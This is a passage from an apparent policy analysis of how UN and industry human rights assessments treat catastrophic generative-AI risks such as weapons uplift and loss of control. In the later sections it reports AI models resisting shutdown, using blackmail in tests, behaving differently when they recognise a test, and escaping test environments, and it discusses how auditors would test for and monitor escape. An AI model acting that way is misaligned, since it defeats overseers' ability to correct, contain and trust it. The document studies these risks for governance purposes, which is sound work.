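For each harm, the assessors invent an example and explain how the people and organisations in the chain could be connected to it. In the disinformation example, workers mislabel data, a company releases a model that anyone can modify, and app stores fill up with tools that lack safeguards. Groups aligned with foreign interests then use the tools to fake recordings of opposition leaders, and many voters believe the recordings are real.

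The usual measures of severity did little to distinguish the 18 harms. The assessors expected almost every harm to be very large in scope because so many people use generative AI, while gravity and reversibility depended on the situation. They also found likelihood less informative for a whole industry than for a specific product. The tables therefore contain no scores, and they present a chatbot giving someone the wrong tax deadline in the same format as a power cut.

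Assessors may also leave the likelihood box empty for hazards that aren't catastrophic. A single company could fill it in more easily for ordinary harms, because it could count how often its own chatbot leaked personal data.

### Weapons in the background chapter

BSR warns that large models sometimes develop dangerous capabilities that nobody specifically programmed. Its examples include weapons acquisition, deception and "self-proliferation", the ability of a model to spread copies of itself. It also describes models that might accumulate power and resources or carry out tasks without human control. BSR says these capabilities could affect human rights, depending on the behaviour and how long people take to identify and address it.

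The assessors could have listed a pandemic under bodily integrity, since that group includes the right to life. The closest entry to weapons uplift is help with violence or harassment. In its example, a criminal lures a victim to a mugging by imitating the voice of a loved one. The attacker chooses one victim, whom an investigator could later identify.

The entry closest to loss of control is the failure of critical systems, in which an AI interface on a utility's control panel misreads an instruction and cuts off the electricity. The assessors link this to poor integration, inadequate training and employees who don't check the outputs. Better training would help with an AI system that makes mistakes, but much less with one that had stopped responding to the employees.

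The list does include cyberattacks, as a threat to property. The entry covers scams, phishing and data breaches, and its example is a trick that makes a model leak personal data. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals would also belong under the right to life.

The way the assessors chose harms probably explains much of this. They concentrated on rights that generative AI is likely to affect whatever its use. They also relied on their experience with particular products, and nobody has experienced an AI-assisted pandemic. They describe the list as illustrative and tell companies to look for other harms in specific contexts, so leaving out a pandemic doesn't mean they considered one impossible.

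Still, the omission supports one of the critics' worries. The assessors knew about the capability and had a suitable right available, but didn't connect the two. The UN's severity-first rule could not correct this because the assessors never listed a pandemic.

### Adding a nineteenth harm

An invented entry for weapons uplift shows how well BSR's format could represent it.

| Part of the entry | Possible answer |
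|---|---|
| Right | Life |
| Example | A novice uses a chatbot to overcome a problem in making a virus, and an outbreak follows |
| Data supplier | Leaves hazardous virology papers in the training data |
| Foundation model developer | Tests the model for bias but not for help with laboratory work |
| Downstream developer | Builds a laboratory assistant without filters |
| Deployer | Sells it without checking who the customers are |
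| User | Hides the purpose of the questions |
| Vulnerable groups | People with weak immune systems or no hospital nearby |

Every line has a sensible answer, which counts against the claim that a rights assessor has nowhere to record this hazard. But an assessor needs the five lines about the chain to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, because the others cover only the right, the example and the vulnerable groups. BSR describes its analysis of the chain as an addition that assessments of specific products don't typically need. The format also has no line for how much the model raises the chance of an outbreak.

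The frontier-model template left open whether an anonymous user counts as one of a company's business relationships. BSR's analysis includes users among those relationships. On this reading, a developer would be at least "directly linked" to an attack by someone who used its model.

A developer could also have "contributed" to the attack, a closer connection than being linked to it, and should then help provide a remedy, which a company that is only linked to a harm doesn't have to do. BSR says whether a developer contributed depends largely on whether it could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it had adequate safeguards. This gives developers a reason to test and filter their models. But if an attacker got past good safeguards, the developer would probably owe the victims' families nothing under the UN Guiding Principles, even if a million people had died.

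BSR is cautious about how much a foundation model's developer can do, because the same output can be harmful in one product and acceptable in another. A children's learning app should never tell a child "I will kill you", but a novelist might want a character to say it. This is a good reason to leave some filters to downstream developers, but a weaker one for detailed help with a dangerous virus, which is legitimate for a small number of researchers and risky in nearly every consumer product. BSR still recommends considering a gradual release and screening downstream developers, partly because a developer cannot recall a model after making it freely downloadable. Both measures would also make weapons uplift less likely.

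### Amnesty International and the data pipeline

Amnesty International used the same kind of units for a narrower purpose in its 2026 study of popular generative AI tools. Its researchers assessed the tools against human rights law, using academic work, civil society reports, news investigations and the companies' own documents. They focused on how developers collect, process and scale up training data.

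Assessors have found that models built on unlawful web scraping invade privacy on a massive scale. They have also reported discriminatory outputs, wrongful removal of posts in languages that content filters handle badly, and a risk that chatbots will manipulate what people think. Larger models need more energy and water, which burdens communities near data centres.

With this focus on the data pipeline, researchers have little reason to study what a novice could do with a model's answers. Weapons uplift could still come up in a study of training data, because a developer might reduce it by removing certain research papers. BSR recommends a similar precaution against a different harm, advising data suppliers not to put sexual images and pictures of children in the same dataset. A rights assessor who already asks about that could also ask whether the data includes virology papers.

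Amnesty argues that mass scraping is a choice and points to small language models as an alternative. These are often specialised and trained on industry-specific data, and Amnesty considers them less prone to the problems of large models. That may be true of privacy and discrimination, but the biology tool described earlier is also small and specialised, and it could help someone make a virus without using anyone's personal data.

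### What developers put on their lists

AI companies' safety frameworks start with the hazards to which BSR gave little attention. Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul and found that the companies tend to focus on predefined categories, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A framework is a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks, so it describes what the company plans to look for. The results for a particular model belong in a separate report.

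| Hazard | BSR's assessment | Developers' frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | A dangerous capability, with no entry under any right | One of the main categories |
| Cyberattacks | A threat to property | One of the main categories |
| Loss of control | Mentioned as background; the nearest entry is system failure | Included, but with very underdeveloped safeguards |
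| Unfamiliar risks | Assessors should keep looking for new harms | Very weak commitments to look for them |

These frameworks are mostly not meant to cover discrimination, lost jobs or leaks of personal data. A company may assess these harms elsewhere, so a framework that concentrates on weapons is poor evidence that the company ignores discrimination.

A company that lists a hazard may still assess it poorly. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against 65 criteria, and the totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would score only 54%. For loss of control, companies typically described open research directions instead of safeguards they could already use. The scores measure written commitments, so a company might do better or worse in practice.

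BSR complains that many of the developers' tests measure what a model can do instead of how it affects people, which is the reverse of the critics' complaint about rights assessments. BSR's complaint also seems fair, because a company can't learn from a laboratory test which patients an outbreak would reach first.

### Does starting from rights find more harms?

BSR's guide for practitioners claims that assessors identify harms more comprehensively when they start with all internationally recognised rights. It warns that assessors who rely only on a ready-made list of risks are more likely to miss something and more exposed to the biases of their own background.

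The developers' frameworks give this some support, since they use fixed categories and do little to find unfamiliar risks. BSR's assessment supports it less. BSR notes that many or all of its 18 harms had already appeared in lists from the UN, AI companies and academics, and says it contributed by expressing them in human rights terms. Starting from rights also did not lead BSR to list weapons uplift, which a ready-made list of catastrophic hazards would have included.

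BSR recommends that rights assessments draw on technical tests, including red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. If red teamers found that a model could troubleshoot a failed virology experiment, the rights assessor could add the right to life to the list of affected rights and investigate who would be most vulnerable.

In an example from the same guide, a biotech company assesses its use of generative AI to discover drugs and finds that the most severe potential effects concern the rights to health, life, science and access to information. The example doesn't specify the harms. A model that designs medicines might also help design poisons, so an assessor considering the right to life would have good reason to consult a toxicologist about this risk.

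### Unpublished assessments

These documents are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. BSR wrote in its 2025 guide that it and others had carried out many standalone AI assessments for companies, but none had been published in full. In its assessment of the generative AI industry from the same month, BSR wrote that a few had been, and cited one by Microsoft covering cloud services and AI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since shared an assessment of how AI and machine learning interact with its projects, announced under the title *Making sure AI serves people and knowledge stays human*.

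Other companies build human rights into internal procedures, whose results outsiders may never see. Representatives of Google and the telecoms company Telenor stressed this approach at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management*. Companies are especially likely to keep findings about weapons private, so published assessments may understate rights assessors' interest in catastrophe.

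Outside assessors need more than the reports themselves. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review of more than 150 documents by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, which examined how well 13 model providers report their models' effects. The review tracked practices such as sharing usage information and reporting incidents. Usage figures could help an assessor estimate how many people a common harm reaches, and incident reports could reveal attempts to misuse a model before one succeeds.

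Limited scope is another reason for caution. A client may ask about only one product, or the law may restrict an assessment to one kind of use, as with Canada's questionnaire, which covers administrative decisions. If an assessor was never asked about attacks by strangers, we can infer little about the units from the absence of such attacks in the assessment.

An experiment could test whether starting from a list of rights makes assessors miss catastrophic risks even when the assessment's scope is broad enough to include them. Researchers would give 60 teams the same description of a frontier model and tell them all to include improbable harms and misuse by strangers. Twenty teams would start from a list of rights, 20 from threat scenarios, and 20 from the list of rights together with the results of capability tests. Suppose 18 of the scenario teams listed the risk that the model could help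 people build weapons, but only six of the teams with rights alone did. If 17 of the teams with both rights and test results also listed it, the main problem would be missing technical information, which a developer could supply while assessors still started from rights. If only seven did, starting from rights would probably be causing assessors to overlook the risk.

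## How UN human rights bodies have described risks from generative and frontier AI

In 2023, the B-Tech project of the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), which works with technology companies on applying the UN Guiding Principles, published a taxonomy that lists human rights and the risks to them connected to generative AI. From then until September 2026, UN human rights bodies mostly described AI in terms of particular rights, groups of people and uses. That month, Volker Türk, the head of OHCHR, warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

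### The B-Tech taxonomy

Lazzaro (2024) reported in *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers* that the taxonomy covers ten human rights: freedom from physical and psychological harm; equality before the law; privacy; property; freedom of thought and opinion; free expression and access to information; taking part in public affairs; work; the rights of the child; and culture, art and science. B-Tech starts from rights to draw attention to "specific harms to people's dignity and equality" and to give companies and regulators norms they have already agreed on, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*.

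None of the ten headings is the right to life, so an assessor would have to record deaths under physical and psychological harm, along with beatings and threats. The headings sort harms by the kind of interest at stake, not by size, so a mugging and a pandemic would fall under the same heading. The assessor could still record how many people each might kill, though the headings don't prompt this.

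The taxonomy works better for harms that have no named victim. If someone releases a fake recording of a candidate the night before an election, an assessor can enter it under public affairs and list the country's voters as the affected people, without knowing who heard the recording or changed their vote. The assessor could equally enter "everyone at risk from an outbreak" under physical harm. In both cases the assessor has identified a right and a population, but still has to find out how likely the harm is and what the model adds to it.

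An OHCHR official interviewed in UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world* cited the taxonomy and said that the implications of generative AI depend on the type of tool, the sector and the wider context, such as the state of the rule of law in a country. Considering these factors makes sense for a chatbot in a school or a hospital, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it before anybody knows in which sectors or countries it will be used.

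### Resolutions and reports up to 2026

The UN Human Rights Council has 47 member states, and its resolutions do not bind governments. While the Global Digital Compact was still a proposal, the Council adopted a resolution encouraging governments and technology companies to put the Guiding Principles into practice, including through due diligence. It returned to the subject in *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote.

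A UN Human Rights Council (2026) resolution on disinformation went further beyond individual victims. It expressed concern that generative AI makes disinformation faster and more widespread, "eroding trust within societies", with possible effects on elections and public trust in democratic systems. This is a societal harm in Smuha's sense. The resolution shows that governments can agree on a text about such harms, but they did not have to agree on how to measure trust or how much of its decline to attribute to one AI model, which an assessor would find difficult.

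The Council also appoints independent experts, most of whom study one right or one group. In June 2026 Irene Khan, the expert on freedom of opinion and expression, presented a report on AI and free speech (Dolgoff, 2026, *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere*). A week later the Council discussed AI with its working group on discrimination against women and girls (Mullen, 2026, *The Working Group on the Discrimination of Women and Girls calls for*). Experts with these mandates have little reason to examine a pandemic, which would kill men and women alike. But the Council has also appointed experts on hazards, including toxic waste and climate change, so it could create a similar post for frontier AI.

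The Council's Working Group on Business and Human Rights had the most obvious opportunity to discuss frontier models. Its report *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) draws on more than 75 written submissions and finds that technology can harm virtually every internationally recognised right. However, the report covers governments and companies that buy or use AI without developing it, and concentrates on "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific tasks. That scope includes a city's fraud-scoring program but not a company's decision about whether to release a frontier model, because the company is a developer and its product is general.

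The restriction mainly reflected a division of labour. The Working Group noted that the duty to respect rights applies at every stage of a system's life, and referred readers to B-Tech for the responsibilities of technology companies. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, OHCHR presented a report at the same Council session on how the Guiding Principles apply to companies that design and develop AI.

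Türk's own language was also general at this stage. In his September 2025 update to the Council, he described human rights as a compass for the challenges of the time, "from the climate crisis to technological developments" (Türk, 2025, *Oral Update by High Commissioner Volker Türk*).

He made a more specific comparison at another event, according to a United Nations transcript. He said that a new drug goes through 10 to 15 years of trials and regulatory review before it reaches the market, and asked whether anyone takes the same care with AI. A drug regulator doesn't need to know which patients will suffer a side effect, because a trial tests the product and estimates how often the side effect occurs. This is closer to hazard assessment than to the Guiding Principles, which focus on specific people in a specific context. But trials usually miss very rare harms. If a drug kills one patient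 in a million, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 0.3% chance of recording a death.

### Türk's address of 7 September 2026

Türk opened the Council's 63rd session with a half-hour speech, mostly about wars, poverty, repression and discrimination. He introduced AI as one of several threats to rights that are "unfamiliar, even unprecedented" and made people's relationship with AI a priority for the coming years. The UN's office in Geneva published a recording and transcript of the speech, cited here as Türk (2026), in *HRC63*.

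He then said he shared "the concerns of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk". In his view, AI is "too powerful" if it breaks out of its developers' test environment or blackmails them to avoid being switched off. He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety and security before it is too late.

Türk called for three things at a minimum: red lines agreed by the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains, independent verification, and much closer cooperation between companies on security. He also promised to write to AI companies within days. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the transcript contains no company names.

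Both of his examples had precedents: the Hugging Face breach that summer, and tests, published by more than one company, in which a model used something like blackmail.

Türk's test for whether an AI system is too powerful concerns what the system does. It mentions no affected group or infringed right, and the only people it mentions are developers whom the system blackmails. The Next Web contrasts this with the EU's prohibited practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, which all concern how someone uses AI on people. A model could be too powerful by Türk's test while still in a sealed laboratory, before anyone outside the company had used it.

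The UN Human Rights Committee's demands about weapons of mass destruction provide some precedent for this. In the same speech, Türk supported an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement. That demand is also based on what the weapons can do, although he could already cite the deaths of three Ukrainians reportedly killed by fully autonomous Russian drones in August.

The sentence has some problems as a test of power. Whether a system escapes depends partly on its test environment, so a mediocre model might get out of a carelessly built one while a much more capable model stays inside a good one. Blackmail is an even less reliable sign of power, because writing a threatening email takes little skill. A developer should want to know if a weak model does this, since it shows a bad disposition, but a strong model that never threatens anyone could be far more dangerous in the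 wrong hands.

The test also does not cover weapons uplift, because a chatbot that helps a novice grow a virus is doing what the user asked, without escaping or resisting shutdown. The speech therefore sets a rough threshold for loss of control but covers the risk of AI-assisted weapons only through its general demand for red lines.

It is also unclear how literally Türk meant "existential". His office said the risks include disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). Such disruption would be serious, but a country can recover from a failed phone network or even a corrupted election. An assessor guided by these examples could record them under HUDERIA's areas for democracy and the rule of law without considering human extinction.

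After discussing the red lines, Türk said "we also need to consider" the human rights impacts of AI on employment, democracy and the environment. The order suggests that he sees the existential threat and the rights impacts as separate subjects that both need attention, much as supporters of two assessments do. But a few words in a speech are weak evidence of an institutional position, and he also presented human rights as the way to navigate all of these issues.

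He cited insiders' concerns, which may make rights advocates who distrust the AI industry uneasy, because some advocates think insiders exaggerate the danger to gain influence over regulation. But he used those concerns to ask for outside verification, which The Next Web describes as the demand the industry has most consistently resisted. He also complained that "a handful of men" hold almost unlimited power over the technology.

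Neither Türk nor the Council can impose red lines. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with an independent body to enforce them. The Next Web reported that no such agreement existed a year later.

### The scientific panel's preliminary report

Two months before the speech, another UN body wrote about catastrophic outcomes in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to assess evidence about AI. Its 40 members are experts from around the world who serve in a personal capacity, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

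It is not a human rights body. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and it does not hear complaints or decide whether a government has broken a treaty. Its findings therefore can't establish that a developer or state has infringed anyone's rights, but they can help establish what was foreseeable, which matters for a government's duty to protect life.

The panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its examples include novices using AI maliciously in biotechnology and cybersecurity. It finds that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and reports laboratory cases of AI systems violating safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

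The experts are more cautious about weapons. They list malicious use of chemical and biological technology among the subjects on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They write that studies show AI steadily lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could produce a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. This is a more useful entry for a likelihood box than "unlikely", because it makes clear that the experts don't know.

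The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters. Its remit therefore covers a private novice who uses a chatbot to make a virus but not a government laboratory that does the same for its army, though the difference would matter very little to a victim of the outbreak. Human rights bodies have no such restriction, which is one reason not to leave catastrophic risks entirely to the panel's scientists.

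The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses loss of control and human rights in separate parts of its report. Its human rights findings cover privacy, discrimination, children, free expression, democracy and access to justice, but they do not list the right to life or include deaths already linked to chatbots. The case of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with an AI companion appears instead in a section on how AI erodes shared reality. He was an identifiable person with a right to life, so the difficulty of naming victims can't explain the omission. More likely, the panel organised its material by technology and subject and didn't go back to check which rights each finding affected.

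The panel said that AI agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". A rights assessor may then be unable to name anyone who decided to act, even when the victim is obvious, as Services Australia was in the Medicare breach.

The panel also concludes that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, "including model, tools, environment and users". For weapons uplift, this would include the attacker, as a user, and the laboratory software the model can operate. The people an outbreak would kill, whom a rights assessor would put first, are on the list only if the evaluator counts them as part of the environment.

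The panel endorses human rights impact assessments, calling them established tools for identifying and reducing AI's risks. It also finds that there are more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and that these rarely measure real-world effectiveness. If impact assessments are among them, the endorsement rests on little evidence that they work, and the panel offers no evidence that they work for catastrophic risks.

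### From a warning to assessment steps

Türk's speech contains no procedure an assessor could follow, but his office had come much closer to providing one in a report on human rights due diligence for AI, published on 18 June 2026. According to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by the digital policy project CADE, the office wants governments to require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in real use. It also wants assessors to look for collective and cumulative harms as well as individual ones, and to consult technical experts as well as affected communities.

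The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* adds that due diligence should capture indirect and cumulative impacts from multiple AI agents. This would help with the earlier example of 500 systems that each slightly raise the chance of a blackout.

OHCHR also applies the precautionary principle, under which a government should refrain from using a system, or ban the use altogether, where nobody can effectively reduce the risks. This is a kind of red line that does not depend on weighing the harm against the benefits. But OHCHR applies it specifically to law enforcement, borders, welfare and the military, not to the release of general-purpose models. The report's duties do extend to design and development, so a government could reasonably argue that the principle covers such releases too.

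The table applies the five texts to two cases. In the first, a novice makes a virus with a chatbot's help. In the second, an agent breaks out of its developer's test environment and is caught before it harms anyone.

| Text | Virus made with a chatbot's help | Agent that breaks out of a test |
|---|---|---|
| B-Tech taxonomy, 2023 | Physical harm, the same heading as for a mugging | No obvious heading |
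| UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, 2025 | Mostly out of scope, since a chatbot is not narrow AI | Out of scope, since the agent is still in development |
| OHCHR on due diligence, June 2026 | The state should regulate the developer, but the release is not on the high-risk list | Covered in principle by duties on development |
| Scientific panel, July 2026 | A risk of unknown size | Evidence about loss of control |
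| Türk's speech, September 2026 | Not covered by his test | Too powerful |

An assessor could take the duty to assess, an independent auditor and a rule for stopping from the June report, and an event to look for from the September speech. The remaining work is mostly technical and is harder than either text suggests.

The auditor would first have to define an escape, for example as an agent reaching any computer outside the test network without permission. Suppose the auditor then runs the agent 600 times on difficult tasks and sees no escapes. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200 (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, if customers ran the agent 100,000 times a day under similar conditions, there would be about 500 escapes a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million runs with no escapes.

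The scientific panel reports that models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so even three million test runs without a failure might be misleading. The auditor would also want to monitor the agent after release, as the June report recommends, and to require an extra layer of security in case the tests were wrong.

The auditor would then need to know what must happen when a model fails. Türk did not specify whether a company must delete a model that is too powerful, repair it, or just keep it off the market. An agent that escaped because of a simple fault in the test network might be safe to release once engineers had fixed the fault, but an agent that escaped by discovering an unknown weakness in well-designed software probably would not be, because it could find other weaknesses.

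Finally, someone has to explain in writing why this concerns human rights. A short entry under the right to life would be enough, with the auditor's record of what the agent did as evidence. B-Tech could add such an entry to its taxonomy under physical harm, with a reference to the technical tests. The panel plans briefs on subjects including child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The briefs or the report could specify which tests are reliable enough for assessors to use.
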